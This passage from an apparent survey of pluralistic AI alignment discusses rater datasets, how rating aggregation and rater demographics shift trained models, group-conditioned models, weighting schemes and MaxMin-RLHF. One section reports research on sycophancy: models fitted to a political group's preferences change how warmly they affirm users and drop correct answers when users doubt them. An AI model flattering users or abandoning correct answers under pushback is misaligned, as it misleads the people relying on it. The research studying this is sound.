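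GPT-4o mislabels some answers, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out that the same judge chose the answers and scored the results, so a trained model only had to learn that judge's preferences. This makes the failure of ordinary sampling convincing. The success of varied sampling is less convincing because, as they acknowledge, they tested it on only these two dimensions. The experiment also included no disagreement between raters. It shows that a model can learn one consistent preference from varied answers, but not that a mixed pool of people would produce a model with a smaller opinion gap.

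A preference recorded in the data does not always show up in the model's answers, because a large β can keep an answer rare even when most raters prefer it.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset from real raters. The version published in 2026 has 233,319 comparisons, each a choice of one answer from four. The 3,603 raters live in the same five countries as the survey's participants, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers are deliberately varied and the fourth is Llama's default.

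Several features of the dataset make it useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, an overlap that PRISM lacks. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The dataset also records political orientation, which a developer could use to weight raters. In the American sample, 33% of raters lean left and 17% lean right.

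The raters are still far from a cross-section of the public. All of them had to know some English, and 77% of the Americans had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. The researchers released a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education and did not try to balance it on politics.

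The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation for studying opinion gaps. Llama wrote the shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and were encouraged to discuss something that reflected their values. But those conversations mostly don't overlap between raters, so disagreement is harder to measure.

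### Checking the candidates before the raters

A developer who has found an opinion gap can run a cheap test before recruiting new raters. They can turn the survey questions with the largest gaps into realistic user requests, generate candidate answers in the usual way, and count how many sets of answers include both the underrepresented position and another one. If few do, new raters would mostly choose between versions of the same opinion. If many do and the gap persists after training, the raters, their weights and β become more likely explanations. An automated judge can do the counting, but GPT-4o was right on only 80% to 91% of the survey's hand-labelled answers, so small differences in the counts could be due to judging errors.

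A developer has to count the different positions the answers take, because answers can also differ in ways unrelated to the opinion gap. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find how answers differ without guessing in advance. The program converts each answer to a list of numbers, breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and has a language model describe each feature in words. The paper distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend only on the answers, from the preferences raters express, so a developer can examine the first kind before paying for any ratings.

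Applied to PRISM, the method mostly found differences in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options or raised social justice. Both projects gave raters the same instruction to talk about their values, so Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably explain the contrast. Smitha Milli worked on both studies, but the comparison doesn't depend on the value dimensions the earlier one used.

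### What varied answers have revealed so far

More varied answers have not yet revealed much disagreement about values. In Community Alignment, raters differed most over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred them. Adjusting for each rater's preference between the two formats improved predictions of their other choices by about one percentage point on a standard measure of accuracy.

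*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual differences of any kind. The researchers fitted a reward model to data from 200 of the dataset's English-language raters, with one part shared by all raters and another for each person. The shared part predicted unseen choices about three percentage points better than an existing reward model did. Adding the personal parts did not measurably improve the predictions, even for raters with more than 200 comparisons, and the result for PRISM was the same.

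The method can detect disagreement. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. It could still have missed preferences that are weaker than the planted ones, that the reward model represents differently, or that matter only on certain subjects, and the shared prompts avoid the subjects on which surveys find the widest gaps. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that varied answers will reveal large disagreements.

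When raters choose answers that suit their own values, training on their choices risks teaching a model to flatter users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined English-language choices in Community Alignment where the user had made a claim. The chosen answer agreed with the user more than a rejected one did in 16.5% of comparisons, and less in 15.7%. Training on these choices should therefore do little to make a model more agreeable.

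### Whether anyone holds the views a model invents

A model told to be diverse may write answers that nobody wants, or miss answers that many people want. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares models' arguments in public debates with those of human writers. Asking models for diverse answers lowered the share that supported the proposition from 56.1% to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure of 49.7%. But a typical model still covered only about half of the main arguments people made. In one collection of debates, between 48% and 60% of models' main arguments substantially overlapped with something a person had written, and in another only 28% did. Models were also less likely than people to take a strong position.

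A set of candidate answers can look balanced when a developer counts positions for and against, but still leave out the reasons opponents actually give. Raters who reject a weak version of their own view would then appear to prefer the other side.

Candidate answers can also differ in ways that are irrelevant to the prompt. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues found that these answers mostly brought up the environment in response to unrelated prompts, so they doubt that raters were expressing an opinion on environmental policy. A reward model trained on these choices might also penalize answers about the environment when they are relevant.

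One way to tie the variety to real opinions is to start from survey answers. *PLURAL* (2026) uses a language model to turn individual respondents' answers to international values surveys into prompts with preferred answers. Its public sample covers 20 countries. Each preference traces back to a person, so a developer could select respondents who hold the position a model lacks. But the language model that writes the prompts has to infer how someone's views on religion or work would affect the answer they want from an assistant, and all the text is in English. The researchers checked by hand that the results were faithful to the survey answers, but did not check them with the respondents.

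People can also write the missing answers. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 1,000 participants, who could describe a better answer when none of those offered suited them. The researchers used the replies to decide which value dimensions to test. A developer could add such answers to the candidate sets. This would be slower than prompting a model, but at least one person would have wanted each answer.

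## Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained copies of the same models on different groups' ratings to see how much the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers from an "uncensored" chatbot, one without safety filtering. Participants rated each answer on toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings), using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and about three people rated each answer.

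All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". To vary the answers, the researchers told the chatbot to write some as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues used a regression on raters' country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity to predict whether they would disagree, be neutral or agree. The regression also gave each rater a personal baseline, because some raters are stricter than others. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. Whether raters lived in Germany or the United States made no significant difference on any of the five qualities.

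Percentage changes in odds sound larger than they are. If 40% of women call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds for men mean that 35% of otherwise similar men would do so. The regression included 70 comparisons, of which seven were significant at the 5% level, and three or four would be expected by chance alone. The conservatives' higher ratings for emotional awareness were the least certain of the seven.

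The gender difference may also be specific to these prompts. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) found that women rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as slightly less toxic than men did. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) also reports slightly higher toxicity ratings from men. Women may well be stricter than men about answers that insult women without being stricter in general.

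Members of the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. It was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White raters and 0.44 for Black raters. An alpha of 0.38 means that raters disagree 62% as much as they would if their ratings were shuffled at random among the answers.

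The phrase "women's view" of an answer is therefore misleading. If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, two randomly chosen women disagree 48% of the time, and a woman and a man disagree 47% of the time. A model trained on women's ratings learns from women who disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with men.

### Changing the raters

For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black raters. They used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers.

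The share of answers showing emotional awareness was about 5.0 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.7 points higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black raters'. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower than those trained on men's. Each difference appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

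Conservative and Black raters had given the chatbot's answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. DPO learns only from which answer was rated higher, so adding half a point to all of a group's ratings would not by itself change what the model learns. Generosity matters only if it changes the order of the answers or if the researchers sort answers into good and bad at a fixed cut-off. In those cases, generous raters may approve weaker answers and so teach the model a lower standard. A developer therefore can't predict how a group's ratings will affect a model just from knowing that they are higher.

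These comparisons replace one group entirely with another, which is a much bigger change than most developers would make. If the effect is proportional, changing a pool from 70% male to 50% male would lower the toxicity score by about 0.7 points.

The agreement across seven models also makes the differences look more certain than they are, because all seven learned from the same people. Only 138 of the participants were Black, and they supplied 690 toxicity ratings and 690 emotional-awareness ratings. The groups may also have rated different answers. Each participant rated five answers from a shared pool, and 690 ratings can cover at most 39% of it, so some of the difference between two models could come from which answers were in their training data. Training two models on separate random halves of the women's ratings would show how much models differ when the group is the same.

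Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, matched the material more closely, but used artificial raters whose choices came from OpinionQA's survey results. They trained two copies of a model on the same questions and candidate answers, one with 90% Democratic feedback and the other with 90% Republican feedback. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 pairs of training runs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

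The main experiment included no pair of models trained on the same mix of raters, so some of the divergence may be random. A smaller test gives a rough estimate of how much. Two copies of an even smaller Qwen model differed on 3.8% of questions when both learned from the whole population's preferences, and on 31.9% when each learned from its own partisan audience. This was a single run, but it suggests that most of the divergence came from the difference in raters.

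Ratings from real partisans would probably have a weaker effect. Each artificial Republican preferred the available answer that was most popular among Republicans, so even a party split 55 to 45 rated unanimously. This removes the disagreement within groups that Ali and colleagues found so common. The effect was also smaller when Törnberg and colleagues trained the models more gently, with the copies differing on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

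### What happens to a two-to-one split

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters fixed and varied the method for merging their toxicity ratings. Suppose two of three raters disagree that an answer is toxic and the third strongly agrees. The table shows what each method passes on to training, and how much the toxicity scores of models trained with that method fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | What training receives | Reduction in toxicity |
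|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | Disagree, disagree, strongly agree | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest option | Neutral | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | Disagree | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | Disagree two times in three, otherwise strongly agree | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Nothing, because the answer is dropped | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides disagreement and can produce a rating that nobody gave. Under both of these methods, every rater can affect the result.

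Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this dataset, because with about three raters and five options there is often no majority. If each of three raters were equally likely to pick any of the five options, all three would differ 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the answers, so the consensus method left only about 260 for training.

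Discarding ratings can do harm even when there are no minority perspectives to lose. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studied raters who try to report one correct label but make mistakes. It proved that keeping their labels separate is better than combining them when mistakes are frequent or raters are few. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reaches a similar result for models that fit the data well, though majority labels are more robust when the model fits badly. The 53% advantage is therefore good evidence for using all the ratings, but it doesn't show that the minority held different values.

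Keeping a minority's ratings doesn't guarantee that the trained model reflects them either. Majority voting records the winner of a two-to-one split as the unanimous choice. Keeping every rating can have almost the same effect, because a small β turns even a modest majority into near-unanimity.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar problem in practice. The researchers trained a model with DPO on mixed preferences and tracked how strongly it favoured the answers each group had chosen. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the answers the majority had chosen and the answers the minority had rejected.

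### Rating scales and the size of each effect

To compare rating scales, Ali and colleagues reduced a five-point scale to three options by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", then to two by removing the neutral ratings. The five-point version reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary one. DPO needs one answer to score higher than another, and answers rated "agree" and "strongly agree" tie on the coarser scales. The binary version also had fewer ratings. Nobody rated answers on a binary scale, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail, not how people would rate with only two options.

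The effects of technical choices look much larger than the effects of raters when technical effects are given as relative percentages and rater effects as percentage points. The comparison below puts both on the same toxicity scale.

| Change | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 |
| Five-point instead of binary scale | 0.044 |
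| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Every rating instead of the average | 0.013 |

Merging and the training method still matter more than the raters' gender, but the choice of scale matters only slightly more. The ranking may not hold for other qualities. Training on everybody's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the difference of about 0.05 between liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half that increase. Results could also differ for commercial models, because the seven models tested were all uncensored versions with a lot of toxicity to remove.

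### Who judged the results

Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements and agreed with 85% of them. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a comparison between groups, but a small bias towards one group's standards could produce a difference of three to five points.

Evidence of such a bias is strongest for race. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, tested GPT-4o-mini on five datasets of offensive language. In all five, its ratings correlated more strongly with White raters' averages than with Black raters'. In one of the datasets with the largest differences, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.42. Part of the difference may be noise, because most of the datasets had far fewer Black raters, which makes their averages less reliable. But a smaller difference remained when Alipour and colleagues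 analysed individual ratings and accounted for how strict each rater was. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were also closer to those of White raters.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), on the other hand, compared three models on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. Occhipinti and colleagues also found average differences below 0.01 in how well their 23 models matched women and men. None of these studies tested emotional awareness, but they give a reason to distrust the comparison between White and Black raters in particular. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as White raters do, it will give higher scores to the model trained on their ratings, even if Black users would prefer the other one.

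Alipour and colleagues also found that their two AI judges agreed more with raters who were more likely to call a text offensive. Women were the stricter group in the study by Ali and colleagues, so a strict judge could have favoured the model trained on women's ratings.

### Whether less toxicity is better

Ali and colleagues treat a lower toxicity score as an improvement. Few people would object to that for violent threats, which the chatbot sometimes wrote. But the raters disagreed about most answers, and someone who finds a blunt answer acceptable may see a model that avoids it as overcautious. The toxicity scores GPT-4o-mini assigns don't measure whether a model represents such people, whichever of the four targets a developer chooses.

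Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results for merging fit that claim, but their results for groups don't, because the models trained on men's ratings were more toxic by this measure. Aiming only for the lowest score could therefore make the raters less representative, because it would give a developer a reason to stop recruiting men.

One way to test representation would be to have women and men rate answers from both models without knowing which was which. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, changing the mix of raters would change whom the model serves. If both groups preferred the same model, the difference would look more like one of quality. Binns and colleagues ran a simple version of this test with toxicity classifiers and found that training on women's ratings instead of men's made little difference. Classifiers trained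 on women's ratings caught 43% of the comments that women considered toxic, and those trained on men's ratings caught 42%. Both did better on the comments that men considered toxic, at 47% and 46%. Women agreed with each other less than men did, which may have made their judgements harder to predict.

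## Models fitted to one group and ways to combine them

When groups want different answers, a developer can give each group its own model instead of looking for one compromise. A group-conditioned model is a language model or reward model that a developer fits to one group's preferences or prompts with a description of the group. In the invented city, separate models gave the worst-served area a much higher utility than any single model could. Data used to be the main obstacle, since few groups supply enough ratings to train their own model.

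### Learning a group from a few survey answers

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) keeps the language model unchanged and adds a small second network that predicts how a group will answer. The network receives each question and answer option as a list of numbers taken from the language model. During training, the program picks a group at random, gives the network the group's real answers to some questions, and has it predict the answers to the rest. By training on many groups, the network can learn patterns that hold across them, such as which opinions tend to go together. It can then predict a new group's answers from that group's answers to 15 or 20 other questions, without further training.

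The test covered 22 American groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. The predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on the American data and 8.4% higher on the international data. That method, which trained the language model itself to learn from such examples, took 4.7 times as long to train. Pasting the examples into the prompt gave a worse match than telling the model nothing about the group. These figures are dated because they come from Alpaca 7B and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The Llama 2 model matched the American groups less well than giving every option equal probability would have.

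The network predicts how a group's answers divide, such as 60/30/10, so it preserves the disagreement within the group. But it only predicts survey answers, so a developer who wants an assistant to write differently must still use the predictions as a reward in training. Zhao, Dang and Grover also warned that the method would fit a model to a group's harmful preferences as readily as to its other preferences.

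### Thirteen groups and three methods

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, fitted chat models to groups and checked what else changed. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rewrite the Pew questions in OpinionQA as messages a user might send and write replies that argued for each answer option without hedging. They kept 265 of the 1,330 usable questions for testing. They divided Americans into 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status.

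Each training comparison paired a preferred reply, which defended the group's most common answer, with a reply defending another answer. Within each attribute, the data for every group covered the same questions and had the same number of comparisons, from 13,500 per group for gender to 28,170 for politics. The researchers trained models on this data with either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates the preferred replies, or DPO with β set to 0.1. A third method only added a line to the prompt stating the user's group. Applying all three methods for each group to four open models of three to eight billion parameters produced 156 versions.

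A version of a model matched a group on a test question when it gave the highest probability to replies defending the group's most common answer. The original models matched on 40% of questions, averaged over models and groups. Adding a line to the prompt raised this to 41%, supervised fine-tuning to 45% and DPO to 47%.

Prompting did poorly partly because one line contains far less information about a group than thousands of comparisons do. The line also described the user without telling the model to speak for the group. But Occhipinti and colleagues did tell models whose judgements to give, and this still often failed for minority groups. The benefit of a demographic prompt was unrelated to a model's size. Sometimes the prompt moved a model in the wrong direction. For example, Asian raters judged workplace emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but a prompt to judge as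 an Asian person raised the models' politeness scores.

DPO could have improved the match just by making models favour answers that are popular with everyone. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested for this with questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. The original models picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time, versions trained for that group picked it 40.6% of the time, and versions trained for another group within the same attribute picked it 28.0% of the time. The training was therefore specific to the group. A developer also has to know which group a user belongs to, because on these questions the wrong version is slightly worse than the original model.

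### Unequal gains

DPO improved the match for all 13 groups, but the distance between the best- and worst-served groups grew for every attribute. The table gives these distances in percentage points, averaged over the four models, with the best-served group in brackets.

| Attribute | Distance before DPO | Distance after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.6 (Democrats) | 11.7 (Democrats) |
| Gender | 1.8 (men) | 4.6 (women) |
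| Education | 2.1 (some college) | 2.9 (some college) |
| Income | 0.8 (middle) | 3.2 (low) |
| Marital status | 0.4 (never married) | 4.2 (never married) |

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues resampled the test questions 1,000 times to see how much the differences between groups' gains depended on the choice of questions. The 95% intervals for these differences excluded zero for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.4. The interval for marital status started at 0.1, so that result is borderline.

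The interval for gender shows that women gained 6.3 points more than men, but much of that difference offset men's initial lead. The interval does not test whether women's final lead is larger than men's initial lead. Politics is the clearest case of a widening gap, because Democrats started ahead and gained more in all four models.

The researchers regard unequal gains as something to report and investigate, and do not conclude that the training was unfair to anyone. The gains may differ because some groups' answers were further from the original model's, or because some groups are less consistent in their opinions, which would make them harder to learn. The researchers trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much the gains would vary between training runs. For future work, they suggest fitting models to randomly formed groups of respondents, which would help to show how much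 of the inequality is related to demographics.

Whether the wider gap matters also depends on the goal. Training raised the match for Republicans from 35% to 42% and for Democrats from 40% to 53%. This is an improvement if the only goal is to help the worst-served group, but not if the goal is to serve both parties equally well, because the gap between them grew from 5 to 11 percentage points.

### Side effects on advice and accuracy

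Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training a model on what one group likes to hear might increase it, so Zhao, Xiao and colleagues compared each version with its original model on seven measures. For the three measures about advice, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chose cases where readers had decided that the author was in the wrong, and had another model rate the tested models' replies on five-point scales. The other four concerned factual questions, for example how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it. None of the test prompts named the user's group.

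The group a model was trained for clearly affected three of the seven measures. The largest difference was in how warmly a model affirmed the author of a post. Training for Republicans made all four models less affirming, and training for Democrats made three of them more affirming. The two versions differed by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", versions trained for Democrats switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for versions trained for Republicans.

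Some of these changes may reflect a group's opinions rather than sycophancy. One writer had left work for several hours while a grandmother was in hospital, and a supervisor later accused the writer of taking advantage. A version trained for Democrats supported the writer, while the version trained for Republicans defended workplace rules. The most similar question in the training data was whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. The researchers acknowledge that this similarity doesn't prove that the question caused the replies, but it fits their suggestion that the models applied a group's opinions to a personal problem. A developer who fits a model to survey answers should therefore expect its advice to change too.

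Much of this would not show up in an overall sycophancy score, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Nine of the 52 DPO versions looked almost unchanged on average, although at least one measure in each had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Supervised fine-tuning made every version hedge less, by more than a point on the five-point scale, but DPO barely changed hedging. The difference probably comes from the training data. The preferred replies never hedged, so a model trained to imitate them learned not to hedge. The rejected replies in the DPO comparisons didn't hedge either, so hedging didn't affect which reply was preferred.

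### The minority inside each group

Training on a group's most common answer discards the views of everyone in the group who disagrees. If 55% of Republicans choose one answer and 45% another, every comparison still favours the first. Changing β cannot recover the minority's view, because the training data don't record that 45% chose the other answer. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model represents a group's most common view, not its range of views. They defend this choice by arguing that an assistant takes one position in a conversation, and that steerable pluralism, the aim of answering faithfully from a specified perspective, does not require a model to reproduce disagreement within a group.

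The researchers also dropped respondents who leaned towards neither party, and they put widowed, divorced and separated people in one group. We cannot tell from this combined group whether training helped widowed people, who were among those whose opinions the OpinionQA models matched worst.

The city example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a developer fits a separate model to each area's most common answer, and training works perfectly. The table compares each area's opinion gap under the original model and under the area's own model. As before, the gap is the share of answers that would have to change.

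| Area | Residents' answers (L/M/R) | Own model's answer | Gap with original model | Gap with own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 60/30/10 | Always L | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Inner districts | 10/30/60 | Always R | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Old town | 10/10/80 | Always R | 0.7 | 0.2 |

All three models always give their area's most common answer, which gives each area the highest utility it can get. For the suburbs, however, the opinion gap quadruples. The inner districts and the old town end up with identical models, although their residents' opinions differ.

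*No Preference Left Behind*, which found that DPO increasingly favours the majority within a group, proposes a remedy. The model first generates a position and then an answer defending it. One part of the training moves the frequency of each position towards its share in a survey. Another part uses DPO only to make the answer fit the position, so comparisons from people who disagree no longer conflict.

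The researchers tested this method on chats that GPT-3.5 had written from GlobalOpinionQA questions. For American opinions, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the small model Pythia and the survey was 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 after DPO, and 0.07 with the new method. DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning here but better in the experiment with 13 groups. The two results are compatible because the earlier experiment scored only a model's top answer, which DPO is good at changing, whereas this one scored the whole distribution. The models in this test are small and old. The method also requires survey results for the training questions and a separate model for each country.

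### Putting the groups back together

A developer who needs one result for everybody, such as an estimate of what a whole country thinks, has to combine the group models. Combining them cannot recover any disagreement that the group models have lost. Weighting the three city models by population gives 60% L and 40% R. No set of weights can restore M, the median answer and the one 28% of residents want, because none of the models ever gives it.

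In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate national opinion while keeping some disagreement within each group. Their method needs no survey answers for training. For each question and country, a language model selects relevant attributes from a list that includes education, religion and ethnicity. Age and gender are always included. The program lists every combination of these attributes, estimates each group's size by multiplying the national shares, and then removes impossible or implausible combinations. A language model generates a typical member of each remaining group and two or three different opinions that such people might hold. A second model assigns probabilities to the survey's answer options based on each opinion. The program averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

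The test covered 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, with an average of 32 groups in each. In countries where the researchers could check against individual survey responses, writing several opinions per group instead of one reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and actual national opinion from 0.31 to 0.21. The distance for the groups themselves fell from 0.38 to 0.27.

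For the last step, Wu and colleagues compared three sets of weights by distance, where lower is better. Population weights are based on each group's estimated size, and equal weights give every group the same influence. Inverse weights give smaller groups slightly more influence than larger ones.

| Model predicting the answers | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
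| Mistral 7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights came closest for all four models, though the largest improvement over population weights was only 0.008. The near-tie between equal and inverse weights follows from the formula. If a group's share of the population is w and there are n groups,

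inverse weight = (1 − w) / (n − 1)

When there are many groups, w is usually small and each group's influence is close to 1/n. In a Belgian example with 29 groups, the largest group has 11.7% of the population and receives 3.4% of the influence under equal weights and 3.2% under inverse weights. The smallest group has about 0.02% of the population and receives 3.4% under equal weights and 3.6% under inverse weights. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about what would happen if small groups had much more influence than large ones.

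### Why equal weights predicted better

Giving a group that makes up 0.02% of Belgians the same weight as one that makes up 11.7% improves an estimate of what Belgians think. This can happen only if the predictions for some groups or the population shares are inaccurate, because population weights would otherwise reproduce national opinion exactly.

Suppose a developer in the city example predicts the answers of each area and combines them to estimate the city's 40/28/32 split. In one case all the predictions are correct. In the other, the developer wrongly predicts that everyone in the suburbs answers L.

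| Predictions | Error with population weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0.18 |
| Suburbs wrong | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Equal weights do better in the second case because they give less influence to the suburbs, where the prediction is bad. The suburbs still have 60% of the city's residents, so the best remedy would be a better prediction for them.

Wu and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for their own result. Using Qwen2.5, they found that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, so population weights amplified the worst predictions. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between weight and error was only 0.06 in poorer countries, almost exactly zero in richer ones, and between 0.07 and 0.14 on questions about health and the environment. The researchers also measured each group's error against the opinion of the whole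 country instead of the group's own answers, so a perfect prediction for a group with unusual opinions would count as an error.

Two other explanations are at least as plausible. One is that equal weights average out more of the random error in the predictions. Under population weights, the 29 Belgian groups are worth about 16 equally weighted ones, by the effective-sample formula used earlier for raters. The other is that the population weights are inaccurate. Multiplying national shares assumes, for example, that religion is unrelated to age, which is wrong in many countries. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

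None of them supports equal group voice as a target. The researchers scored every estimate by its distance from national opinion, in which people count equally and large groups therefore count for more. Equal weights scored best because they brought the estimate slightly closer to national opinion. Someone who favours equal group voice would want 27/23/50 in the city and would regard a close match with 40/28/32 as a failure. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. If better models or better population data reversed the ranking, that would neither strengthen nor weaken the case for equal group voice.

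When a developer combines groups' scores to train one model, the weights help decide whom the model serves. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses a separate predictor for each group to score a model's answers, then combines the scores into one reward. A plain average tended to leave the worst-served groups behind, and using only the lowest score held back the others. *APPA*'s method keeps every group in the reward but gives more weight to those the model has served badly so far. It improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% compared with the average, and in most tests it achieved a better overall match than the lowest-score method. The same predictors supplied both the training reward and the answers used in testing, so these gains show a closer fit to predicted opinions, which may differ from the groups' real ones.

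## Putting the worst-served people first

To pursue the worst-off target, a developer has to find out during training who is doing worst and adjust the training in response. *APPA* does this for groups that the developer defines beforehand. Preference data often don't record which group each rater belongs to, so *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for inferring the groups from the raters' choices.

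### Why a single reward fails a minority

When one reward model learns from a mixed pool of raters, it fits an average of their preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that picks answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and 20% come from a minority that picks A only 10% of the time. A then wins 74% of all comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a lead of 1.0 points. The majority's comparisons alone would put A ahead by 2.2 points, and the minority's alone would put B ahead by the same amount. The shared model's score gap is therefore off by 1.2 points for the majority and 3.2 for the minority.

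With two groups, the general rule is

distance from the pool's preference to a group's = (1 − group's share) × distance between the groups

In the example, this gives 16 percentage points for the majority and 64 for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same two quantities to prove two lower bounds, one on the error in the reward model and one on how far the trained model falls short of a model made for the group. The smaller and more distinctive the group, the larger its minimum error. With more than two groups, the bounds cover only a group that differs from some other group more than all the rest do.

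Their impossibility result shows only that a reward averaging everyone's preferences can't serve everyone well. Fitting a separate reward model to each group removes the error that averaging introduces. One language model still can't give opposed groups what each of them wants, but separate reward models let a developer decide how to divide the shortfall among them.

### Finding the groups and raising the lowest score

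MaxMin-RLHF starts with several reward models. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refits each model to its group of raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer must choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same person.

The language model then trains towards

the highest possible value of: (lowest average reward among the groups) − (penalty for drift)

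At each step, the program finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise that score. When another group has the lowest score, training switches to that group.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and film reviews. A simulated majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive text, and a minority preferred short text. Training on a single reward produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas a city can't satisfy both people who want more car-free streets and people who want fewer.

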